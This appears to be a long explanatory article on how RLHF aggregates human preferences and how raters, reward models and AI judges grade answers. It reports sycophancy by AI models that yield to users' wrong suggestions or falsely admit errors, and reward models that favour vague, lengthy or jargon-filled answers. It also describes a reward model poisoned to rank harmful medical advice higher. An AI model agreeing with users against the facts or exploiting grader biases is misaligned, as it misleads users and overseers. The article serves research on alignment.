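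In the best-fitting scores, H is 0.24 points ahead of A and 0.37 ahead of B. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often, training raises H's share from 33% to 40% at β = 1, 68% at β = 5 and 89% at β = 10. More doctors ranked A first than any other answer, and A is correct if the first treatment works better, but at β = 10 the model gives A less than 9% of the time.

This outcome depends on where raters put H when it is not their favourite. A doctor who thinks vague advice is useless might rank H below even the treatment they would not choose. If half of each camp did so, H would win only 36% of its comparisons and come last. H loses its lead over A once more than 14% of each camp rank H last.

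| How the doctors rank the answers | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | H's average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% A, H, B; 40% B, H, A; 15% H first | 48.8% | 43.8% | 57.5% |
| Same first choices, but half of each camp puts H last | 58.8% | 55.0% | 36.3% |
| 55% A, H, B; 25% H, B, A; 20% B, H, A | 55.0% | 32.5% | 62.5% |

In the first row, H beats each rival head to head, so most voting rules would choose it. The result in the last row is more specific to the Borda count. A, the correct answer, beats both rivals because 55% of the doctors put it first. But H beats B by 80% to 20%, which raises H's average above A's, so the reward model scores H, the compromise, higher than A.

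By the equation above, H outscores A in that last case only if B makes up more than a sixth of the answers drawn for comparison. That share depends on what the model happened to write. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models often produce one answer in many slightly different wordings, and a reward model can treat each wording as a separate answer. A batch of drafts that repeats a bad answer could raise the compromise above the correct answer without any rater changing their mind.

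Developers can avoid this by taking a majority vote on each pair and training only on the winners. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do so, which replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, a ranking by the number of head-to-head majorities. A would then win in the last row of the table, but H would still win in the first. The fix also needs several raters per pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison, but that evaluator may disagree with most raters. In the last row, for example, a randomly chosen doctor would prefer H to A 45% of the time.

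### How much satisfaction pooling can lose

A compromise may still be the answer that satisfies people most on average. Rankings can't show whether it is, because they omit how strongly people feel. Suppose that in the first row of the table, each rater gets a satisfaction of 1 from their favourite answer, the A and B camps get h from H, and all other satisfactions are 0. Average satisfaction is then 0.45 with A and 0.15 + 0.85h with H. The votes are the same whether h is 0.8 or 0.1, but H scores 0.83 in the first case, which makes it the better choice, and 0.235 in the second, about half as much as A.

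Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment* by dividing the best average satisfaction any model could achieve by the average the trained model achieves. They call the largest such ratio across all possible populations the method's distortion. When h is 0.1, choosing H gives a ratio of 1.9.

In their analysis, each person's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and each person chooses between answers by a Bradley-Terry formula of their own. A number s (their β, which is unrelated to optimisation strength) sets how reliably people choose the answer they like better. If one answer gives a person full satisfaction and the other none, the person picks the better one 73% of the time when s = 1 and 99% when s = 5. With many possible answers and one comparison per person, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

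D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

D(s) is 1.08 when s = 1, 2.5 when s = 5 and 5.0 when s = 10. Without a limit on drift from the starting model, RLHF's worst case is worse than D(s) but no worse than D(s) squared, which is 6.4 when s = 5.

The guarantee gets weaker as raters become more reliable. A very careful rater picks the better answer whether it is slightly or vastly better, so the choice doesn't show how large the difference is. Less reliable raters make more mistakes when the difference is small, so the frequency of their mistakes gives some indication of its size.

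Limiting drift from the starting model can make RLHF's worst case grow exponentially with s. The proof uses three answers. Nearly everyone loves the first, mildly likes the second and gets nothing from the third, which only a tiny minority loves. The second and third almost always lose to the first, but the third loses slightly less often because of that minority. If raters mostly see comparisons with the first answer, the reward model scores the third above the second. If the starting model also almost never gives the first answer, the drift limit means training can only choose between the other two, and it ends up with the third, which is worthless to almost everyone. Gölz and colleagues left open whether such losses occur when raters compare answers from the starting model itself.

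All these bounds describe worst cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled scores rank answers by average satisfaction if people's disagreements are spread in the same way around every answer. In their example of a failure, most users of a college-admissions assistant are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Pooling removes this information, though it is only a slight nuisance to most users and is vital to a few. Ignoring how strongly people feel can therefore produce answers that omit what a minority needs, as well as bland ones.

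### Questions of value and questions of fact

Distortion measures satisfaction, not accuracy, so whether a compromise is a fault depends on the question. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that broad approval is the right aim for answers on contested political values. In their view, a neutral answer should win as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping approval equal between them, so that people who disagree can trust the same source.

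The researchers asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 issues such as abortion and gun control. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers written for the conservative side scored 0.74 with conservatives and 0.48 with liberals. Answers written for the liberal side scored 0.47 with conservatives and 0.75 with liberals. Balanced answers scored 0.68 with conservatives and 0.69 with liberals, the best average of the three if both sides count equally. Only 4% of ratings of balanced answers were very low, compared with 14% for one-sided answers. H wins in the example because of the same broad tolerance.

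These balanced answers did contain arguments, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. Some participants still objected, and one wrote that school vouchers have no second side to consider. Each participant read only one answer per issue, so the ratings do not show which answer participants would prefer in a direct comparison.

On a question of fact, an answer's broad acceptability is weak evidence that it is correct. In the back-pain example, H wins the pooled vote largely on second choices, which are a poor measure of which treatment works. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who supply evidence about a fact from raters who have authority to decide as representatives of the public. When raters supply evidence, developers should choose people with relevant knowledge, and a simple majority vote is defensible because many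 independent judges who are each more often right than wrong will usually be right together. When raters have authority, the sample should be representative, and how to combine the votes becomes a question of fairness. Coyne recommends splitting the rater's task into parts and using the approach that fits each one. For back pain, a developer could ask the doctors which treatment the trials favour and, separately, which answer is clearest.

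Expert disagreement can be evidence that a question is open. If the trials are inconclusive, an answer that explains why is correct, and a firm recommendation is overstated. But H would get the same votes if 40% of the doctors had misread the trials, so we can't tell from the pooled score whether H expresses warranted doubt or a compromise between a right answer and a wrong one.

Other questions have more than one correct answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. An answer that gives both dates and explains the difference is more accurate than either date alone. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 locally relevant prompts, with three people judging each prompt. Two or more answers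 had majority support on 79% of the prompts. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern, so the 79% figure is weaker evidence of distinct, coherent viewpoints than it looks.

### What real preference data show

As of late 2026, researchers do not seem to have trained a model on pooled votes to see whether a noncommittal answer displaces a correct one. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) contains the nearest test of the voting theory. It studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a model to raters' choices without a separate reward model. The data came from CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 sets of rankings. In each set, about 17 people ranked the same four answers.

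Models trained with DPO on these rankings ended up close to the probabilities that the theory predicts. But the researchers caution against equating DPO with the Borda count. The two put answers in the same order when raters give complete rankings and the starting model favours no answer, but DPO's probabilities can change in ways that are impossible under a standard probabilistic version of Borda. In one real case, adding one rater who ranked an answer first cut that answer's predicted probability from 87% to 27%, because the rater's ranking of the other three answers also changed the fit. The experiment supports the theory of how votes become probabilities, but it did not test whether the winning answers were compromises.

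When no compromise answer is available, pooling favours the majority's answer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) warn in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that strong optimisation exaggerates even a slight majority. If H is removed from the example, A beats B by only 52.5% to 47.5%, but a model that initially gave both answers equally often would give A 73% of the time at β = 10.

### Alternatives to a single pooled score

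Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one number, so that a wide range signals disagreement. They tested it on a public dataset in which raters judged helpfulness in half the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half, but they didn't give the reward model labels showing which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into misbehaving. One version of the new model, which ranked answers by the low end of their range, made that mistake on 13%. It judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

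Ranking answers by the bottom of the range would make the compromise problem worse. A is worth nothing to the doctors who favour B, while H is worth at least a little to everyone, so a developer who ranked this way would be even more likely to choose H. MaxMin-RLHF has the same problem because it aims to satisfy the worst-off group as well as possible. The estimated ranges are more useful for finding prompts on which raters disagree, so that developers can send the factual ones to experts.

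Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) replaces the scores with a search for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. Gölz and colleagues proved that NLHF achieves the best possible distortion, D(s), even with a drift limit. It would choose A when 55% of the doctors rank A first, but it would still choose H in the original example, where H beats both rivals. NLHF can also make an answer less likely when a rater moves it up. Holliday and colleagues calculated that in one CoVal case, such a change would lower the answer's probability from 59% to 45%.

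Personalisation removes the need for a compromise by giving different people different answers. If half of users want one answer and half want another, any single policy satisfies people half the time on average, while a personalised one can satisfy everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a personalisation method for overlapping groups of users. On people's ratings of four coffees, the method reduced the average distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 with NLHF to 1.08. Personalisation suits a question of taste like this one, but on a factual question, such as which of two treatments works better, it would recommend the first to people who already believe in it and the second to everyone else, which is close to sycophancy.

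Dierking and colleagues instead let the developer set how often each viewpoint should appear across a model's answers, then maximise reward while staying close to those shares. In their experiments, this raised reward on one cultural value while bringing the mix of views on another closer to its target. They intend the method for prompts where several perspectives should be represented. Someone still has to identify those prompts, because a 40% target for answer B would be a mistake if the trials show that the first treatment works better.

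## Studies of how people grade answers

Raters can push a model toward compromise answers when they are careful but disagree, and toward errors when they are careless. To compare two long answers properly, a rater has to read both and check their facts, but raters who skip the checking still have to choose one. Survey researchers have studied a similar problem for decades, because people filling in questionnaires also have to give answers that they may lack the knowledge or energy to work out.

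### Satisficing in surveys

In 1991 the survey researcher Jon Krosnick applied Simon's idea to people answering questionnaires. A thorough respondent works out what a question means, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgement and reports the result. When that takes a lot of effort, some respondents settle for a satisfactory answer. In weak satisficing they take all these steps, but incompletely or with a bias. In strong satisficing they skip the searching and combining. Krosnick predicted that both would be more common when the question is difficult, the respondent has little ability to answer it, or motivation is low.

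Krosnick listed several typical signs. Respondents may pick the first option that seems reasonable, agree with any statement they are given, endorse the status quo, rate very different things alike, say "don't know" or choose at random.

Most of these habits have a counterpart when people compare two AI answers. A rater may find the first answer acceptable and only skim the second, or give every answer about 70 on a sliding scale. Agreeing with whatever a question asserts resembles accepting whatever a confident answer or the user says. Raters can express "don't know" only if the form offers a tie or a skip, and otherwise they have to guess. Endorsing the status quo has no clear counterpart, except perhaps the preference for typical text.

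Some of these habits do much more damage than others. Suppose 60% of raters check the medical answers and choose the correct answer, 2%, in four comparisons out of five. If the other 40% choose at random, the correct answer wins 68% of all comparisons. Its lead in score is then 0.75 points, down from 1.39 if every rater checked, but training still favours it. If that 40% instead choose the answer that sounds surer, and that answer is wrong, the correct one wins only 48% of comparisons and training favours the error.

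If some graders habitually pick whichever answer comes first, their choices become effectively random when the developer shuffles the order. Shuffling does not cancel out a preference for confident prose, because the prose is part of the answer.

Some respondents have no opinion on a question but answer anyway, and political scientists call these answers non-attitudes. Philip Converse described the pattern in 1964, using interviews in which the same Americans were asked the same policy questions every two years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. The replies to one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity, were consistent with fewer than one person in five holding a fixed view and everyone else answering at random.

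*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, an analysis of the same series of interviews, rejects that conclusion, partly because a person can hold a real attitude and still answer differently at different times. Similarly, a rater who scores one AI answer twice and gives two different numbers may have no preference, or may have one that a single number captures badly.

The concept of non-attitudes, opinions that people give in surveys without really holding them, applies best to ratings of answers about taste or values. A question of fact has a correct answer regardless of how the rater feels, so the closest equivalent is a rater who has not checked whether the answer is correct.

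Researchers have also looked for satisficing among the people who produce training data. *Cascading Biases* (2022) applies Simon's and Krosnick's ideas to workers who wrote multiple-choice questions about a passage of text. It treats two things as signs of satisficing, which are spending little time relative to the length of the passage and making little effort, estimated from the length of the question and the amount of typing. These signs are easy to record but ambiguous, since a skilled worker may also be quick.

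### Confident errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early experiment on what a single quality score measures. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from existing datasets. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error, such as repetition, irrelevance, false statements and refusal of a reasonable request.

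The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the request) lowered it much less. Four types had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of texts.

Raters may be reasonable in giving factual errors little weight, since a how-to guide with one false detail may still be useful, while a refusal leaves the user with nothing. But refusals are also much easier to see. The workers marking errors agreed more on refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on factual errors (0.64). The estimate also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, since these can't lower a score.

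Carelessness alone does not explain the result. Hosking and colleagues accepted only native English speakers whose previous tasks had all been approved. They also included checks that paired a text with one the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters gave the mismatched text the lower score more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. But raters can see at a glance that a text is off topic, so the checks rule out only strong satisficing, in which a rater doesn't engage at all. A rater who reads attentively but verifies nothing would still pass every check.

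The pay suggests that workers had little time to check facts. Raters earned 30 pence for scoring a pair of texts, and their median earnings exceeded £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than 83 seconds. Workers who looked for errors earned 60 pence a pair, which at the same hourly rate allows less than 2 minutes 46 seconds. In that time they had to read the prompt and two texts, and go through the list of errors. For summaries, the prompt included the whole news article. Their instructions also told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google.

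First impressions seem to have influenced some of the workers' judgments. Workers marked the mismatched texts as less factual and more self-contradictory, although being written in reply to something else doesn't make a text less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly decide whether a text is good, then judge the separate errors accordingly.

Their second experiment tested whether tone has the same effect. They gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously, authoritatively, in simple language or in complex language, and collected 1,500 texts. Crowdworkers marked errors as before. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the texts to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

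| Hidden instruction to the model | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Texts with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

When the models had no special instruction, crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did. They reported an eleventh as many in authoritative texts and more than half as many in cautious texts. Crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious texts, which had the fewest by the researchers' count. Reports of inconsistency followed the same pattern. Crowdworkers marked 2.6% of authoritative texts as inconsistent, while the researchers marked 19.3%.

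The researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. They also checked only about 60 texts in each style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is roughly eight texts. The gap between the two groups of judges is too large and consistent to dismiss on these grounds. Cautious texts may have contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

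A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive each text was, and their ratings correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Part of that correlation may arise because the task asked how "assertive and persuasive" a text was, and good texts are usually more persuasive than bad ones. Hosking and colleagues also note that causation could run in either direction. The hidden instructions are better evidence because the researchers controlled them. Texts written to the cautious instruction received the lowest quality scores, while the authoritative instruction raised scores slightly. This comparison is also imperfect, because the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

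Training on these raters' preferences would push a model toward bold answers rather than vague ones, because they disliked cautious answers even when those had fewer mistakes. But people who ask how to make sloe gin don't need much caution, and raters might reward more of it in answers about health or law.

People can also miss many errors and still choose well overall. In a study of answers to programming questions, cited by Hosking and colleagues, 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. People preferred its long, chatty answers to human ones 39% of the time, but they chose the human answers in most comparisons.

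### Agreement with the user

A rater may accept a wrong answer because it sounds confident or because it agrees with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) begins by measuring such agreement in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, GPT-4 correctly named hydrogen as the missing element in sodium bicarbonate. When the user suggested nitrogen but admitted to being unsure, GPT-4 replied that nitrogen was correct. Across two sets of general-knowledge questions, suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%. When the user challenged a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

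All five models dated from 2023 and had been trained on human feedback. Their shared weakness could therefore come from human judgements, but the study included no assistant without such training for comparison. Sharma and colleagues then examined the judgements themselves.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected the human choice with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features. An authoritative tone also helped, which is consistent with crowdworkers' trust in assertive texts. But truthfulness predicted preference too,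 so the raters gave some weight to accuracy.

All else being equal, having one of the favoured features raised an answer's chance of winning only modestly, from 50% to below about 60%. Strong optimisation would still exaggerate an advantage this small.

The analysis depends on GPT-4's labels for which answer was more truthful, and those labels could be wrong because of the same convincing errors that people miss. An answer can also match a user's beliefs because those beliefs are right, and the analysis controls for truthfulness only as well as GPT-4's labels measure it.

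In a more direct test, people chose between a correction and a well-written answer that confirmed the user's mistaken belief. They tended to prefer the correction, but not reliably. Training on the majority's choice would therefore favour correction on most such questions and sycophancy on the rest. The exceptions matter most where a false belief is widespread and the argument for it is persuasive, because users are then least likely to notice that the assistant is wrong.

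### The same rater on different occasions

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether raters have stable preferences for a model to learn. They accept that people can often tell a clearly better answer from a worse one, but they expect the problem Converse described to recur in judgements about neutrality, harm or emotional support. To measure it, they searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once.

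The first dataset, PRISM, contains conversations between AI models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Ghafouri and colleagues paired scores that the same person had given on similar prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By that standard, the typical participant was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs.

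That figure probably exaggerates how often people contradict themselves. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that used the dataset, up to four models answered each participant's opening prompt. Pairs matched by prompt are therefore likely to include different answers to the same question, and a rater who scores a good answer far above a bad one isn't being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also report a much smaller set of 683 pairs, of which 136 (20%) were inconsistent. Of those 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers.

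The cleanest evidence comes from 44 cases in which one person gave exactly the same answer, from the same model, scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. The researchers sorted these cases by what they thought had gone wrong.

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes. One person scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
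- They classed 14 as constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever stands out at the time. One person gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.
- Four looked like failures in carrying out the task. In one, the model had merely repeated the user's question, and the rater gave this 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.
- The last case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view about whether an AI should agree with a political statement.

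The neutral reply is especially relevant to the worry about noncommittal answers because it can seem balanced or evasive, and the same person apparently saw it both ways. If a firmer reply had scored 70 both times, the neutral one would have been rated higher than it the first time and lower the second.

The researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent and acknowledge that they have no base rate, so the cases cannot show how common such reversals are. They also classified the cases by interpretation and treated generic content as a typical mark of a non-attitude, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases with greetings and similar stock phrases ended up in that class.

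Seven of the 25 non-attitudes involved factual questions, and the label fits these poorly. One participant gave two scores, 89 and 15, to the same accurate explanation of whether one can bury a geocache. An accurate answer deserves credit whatever the rater's tastes, so the 15 seems more like a grading mistake than a non-attitude.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 raters from the United States scored how harmful various prompts are. *PluriHarms* (2026) points out that this is different from judging a model's answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning, and 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two technical requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored one reactor request at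 100 and the other at 0. Krosnick's theory would predict more inconsistency on the technical pair, since it is harder to see that two technical requests amount to the same thing.

The reactor requests also show a problem that more raters would not remove. Their average scores were 80 and 65, so the group as a whole reacted to the difference in wording. (Only seven pairs of prompts were similar enough to study, and one researcher judged which were equivalent.)

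Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether raters' inconsistency changes the final labels. They scored each rater's inconsistency by comparing how much the person's ratings varied within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. The less consistent half rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. The researchers report that removing the inconsistent raters switched the majority verdict between harmful and harmless on 18.6% of prompts.

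The flips came from a simulation with panels of five raters. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, changed the verdicts on 17 prompts. Drawing them only from the less consistent half changed the verdicts on 11. Nearly any change of panel will reverse some close decisions. The inconsistency score is also questionable, because a theme can contain both mild and serious prompts. A rater who distinguishes carefully between them may get a worse score than one who marks them all as very harmful. The simulation shows that the verdicts of five people change easily with the choice of raters, but it doesn't show that the excluded raters were wrong.

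Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether these people simply weren't paying attention. They counter that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and score clear cases consistently, and that it varies with the wording and type of content. Age, education, politics and the other traits they examined also predicted very little of it, so it doesn't come from an identifiable group of bad raters. These findings make constant inattention unlikely, but raters could still read the clear cases and attention checks properly and hurry through a difficult prompt. Weak satisficing would produce much the same pattern.

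Purely random inconsistency, as with the greetings, would narrow the gaps between scores without changing which answer most raters prefer. But many raters share the same reactions to wording and tone, so those reactions are not random, and a reward model can learn them.

### How much better grading can get

Developers can hire more raters, choose better ones, ask them different questions or give them help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested several of these options on one task. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini models had given to users, and obtained reference labels from high-quality raters. They then asked 475 other people whether each sentence was accurate. These participants were recruited online for general competence rather than skill in checking facts. They could search the web and took about 2.4 minutes per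 sentence.

| Who decided whether a sentence was accurate | Decisions that matched the reference label |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of about five people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI where it was confident, people elsewhere | 89.3% |
| The same division, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

These participants only had to check facts, and they had more time for one sentence than Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers typically had to score two texts. They still got a quarter of their decisions wrong. Accuracy of 75% can also hide a poor record of catching errors. If 80% of the sentences had been true, a rater who approved all of them would have been 80% accurate without catching any errors.

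Adding raters helped less than it would have if their mistakes had been unrelated. In that case, a majority of five people who are each right 75% of the time would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority was right 80.6% of the time, so people must often have made mistakes on the same sentences. A majority vote doesn't remove mistakes that most raters share, and a reward model fitted to the votes would learn them.

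Choosing raters more carefully can improve both accuracy and value for money. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" was singular or plural in a text. The researchers had to discard the labels from 23 of 41 crowdworkers, which raised the price of 100 usable labels from $41 to $93. Locally recruited students cost $69 per 100 labels and were right 80.8% of the time, more often than crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English. Before any labels were discarded, 100 correct labels cost $60 from crowdworkers and $85 from students, but after the discards the students were cheaper.

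Annotators' training and effort may matter even on straightforward tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 people recruited online labeled texts from published studies. AI models agreed with the studies' original coders most on tasks where those coders agreed with one another. The online workers agreed with the coders less than the models did, on both clear and unclear tasks. If difficulty were the only obstacle, the workers should have matched the models on the clear tasks.

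Both studies concern short labels with fairly definite answers, so their figures don't directly apply to comparing two pages of advice. Neither separates the effect of pay from that of selecting different people. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained raters with suitable incentives would reduce the biases they found, but they didn't test this.

Their data do support a simpler change, which is to have workers look for specific errors before they give a text an overall score. This makes the score depend more on the errors. In almost every case, the scores of workers who had done this followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who only judged quality. The change can't help with errors that workers miss, and they missed most of the errors in assertive texts.

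To detect unstable judgements, Ghafouri and colleagues propose showing each rater some items twice. They recommend repeating 5–8% of items, at least 20 items apart, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. For a $5,000 job with 10,000 ratings, repeating 5% would add $250. A more thorough version also includes reworded items to check whether scores change. In the most thorough version, raters repeat 20–30% of the work after a week or two and answer interview questions about how they understood the task, which roughly doubles the cost. For greetings and other routine exchanges, the researchers suggest asking only whether a reply is acceptable, which would build Simon's kind of threshold into the grading.

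These studies leave open whether dropping or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. Repeated items measure consistency, but a consistent rater can still be wrong. For example, someone who always trusts the more assertive answer would get a perfect consistency score.

AI assistance addresses accuracy more directly, at least where evidence is available. The fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each, selects quotations and reasons from them to reach a verdict. It does this 50 times, takes the most common verdict and uses the share of runs that agree as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for only those sentences raised overall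 accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, even though people were less accurate than the AI across all sentences.

How well people use the assistant depends heavily on what it displays. When people saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much, including when it was wrong. When they saw only search results and quotations, they made better use of the help, and accuracy for the whole set reached 91.3%. A rater who settles for an acceptable answer can copy a finished verdict, but must still make a judgement when shown only quotations.

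As raters improved with practice, even showing them the evidence alone stopped helping, and the displays that pointed more strongly to an answer made them less accurate. Assistance that helps new raters can therefore cause errors among experienced ones, unless developers keep testing it against reference labels.

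## Tests of reward models and AI judges

Training usually rewards a model for answers that score well with an automated grader, such as a reward model or an AI judge, rather than directly for answers that people prefer. Researchers therefore test these graders separately.

An automated grader can be more reliable than the individual raters whose choices it was trained on, because training on many choices averages out much of the raters' random inconsistency. It can also make mistakes that no rater makes. For example, if raters tend to choose medical answers written by experts, and experts use more technical terms, a reward model may learn to reward the terms themselves. It may then give a high score to an answer that uses them but explains nothing.

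### Changing one feature at a time

Two ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference a grader is responding to. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. They had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

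The five features were length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which meant making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For a question about the benefits of exercise, an unhedged answer can be specific (exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes) or vague (exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being).

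For each feature, four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared 100 pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote served as the human verdict.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon. They chose the jargon-heavy version 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 20.9% of the time. If the models and people had chosen independently at those rates, they would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs, so the models' choices on jargon were not useful for predicting what people would choose.

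The reward models chose the vague version in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did. They chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. The AI judges also differed from people most on length and vagueness. They favoured sycophantic answers in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

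The human judgments are less reliable for some features than for others. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people voting at random would average 75% on that scale. The raters averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, so the majority vote on any single pair for those features means little, although the overall preference against longer answers is clear. Agreement was much higher on vagueness, at 85.7%. But those questions were about research on language processing, so three of the researchers judged the pairs, and they knew what the study was about.

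Layout may also have raised the vague answers' scores. In the paper's example, the vague version is a series of points with headings and the specific version is prose, so some of the reward models' apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for lists.

### Where the leanings come from

The reward models' training data explain part of the pattern. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the dataset used to train all four models. When only one answer was a list, human annotators preferred it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time. People mostly rejected jargon when the answers differed in little else, so its small advantage in the training data probably came from something that accompanied it, such as expertise.

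Vagueness is harder to attribute to the raters. Its correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the specific answer. A model can therefore learn to be vague from its grader even though the raters dislike vagueness. In the pooled vote on back pain, by contrast, the noncommittal answer won because most of the doctors found it tolerable. Better-paid or more careful raters would not fix a fault that arises in fitting the reward model, unless their comparisons happened to include more cases in which a vague answer loses.

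Bharadwaj and colleagues created such cases by taking training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature and having GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. The other changes, a small drop for length and small rises for structure and sycophancy, were well within the margin of error.

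The retrained reward models did about as well as before on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better answer. This is only mildly reassuring, because such tests can miss large faults. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs that ranked harmful medical advice above sound advice. The model then scored harmful advice above sound advice in 86% of pairs from seven other fields, such as law and personal finance, up from none before. Its overall score on RewardBench 2, a later version of the test, fell only from 83.8% to 78.5%.

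### Length, and corrections that overshoot

Developers have known for years that reward models favour long answers, and some have curated their training data to prevent it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether the bias remained, using school mathematics problems. Each reward model compared a wrong answer with a correct one. The correct answer was either concise (about 170 words) or padded to nearly 480. Padding should make no difference to a model that grades only on correctness.

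An older reward model usually chose the correct answer when it was padded, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models, trained on data meant to remove the preference for length, tended to give a correct answer a lower score for being long, sometimes lower than a shorter wrong answer.

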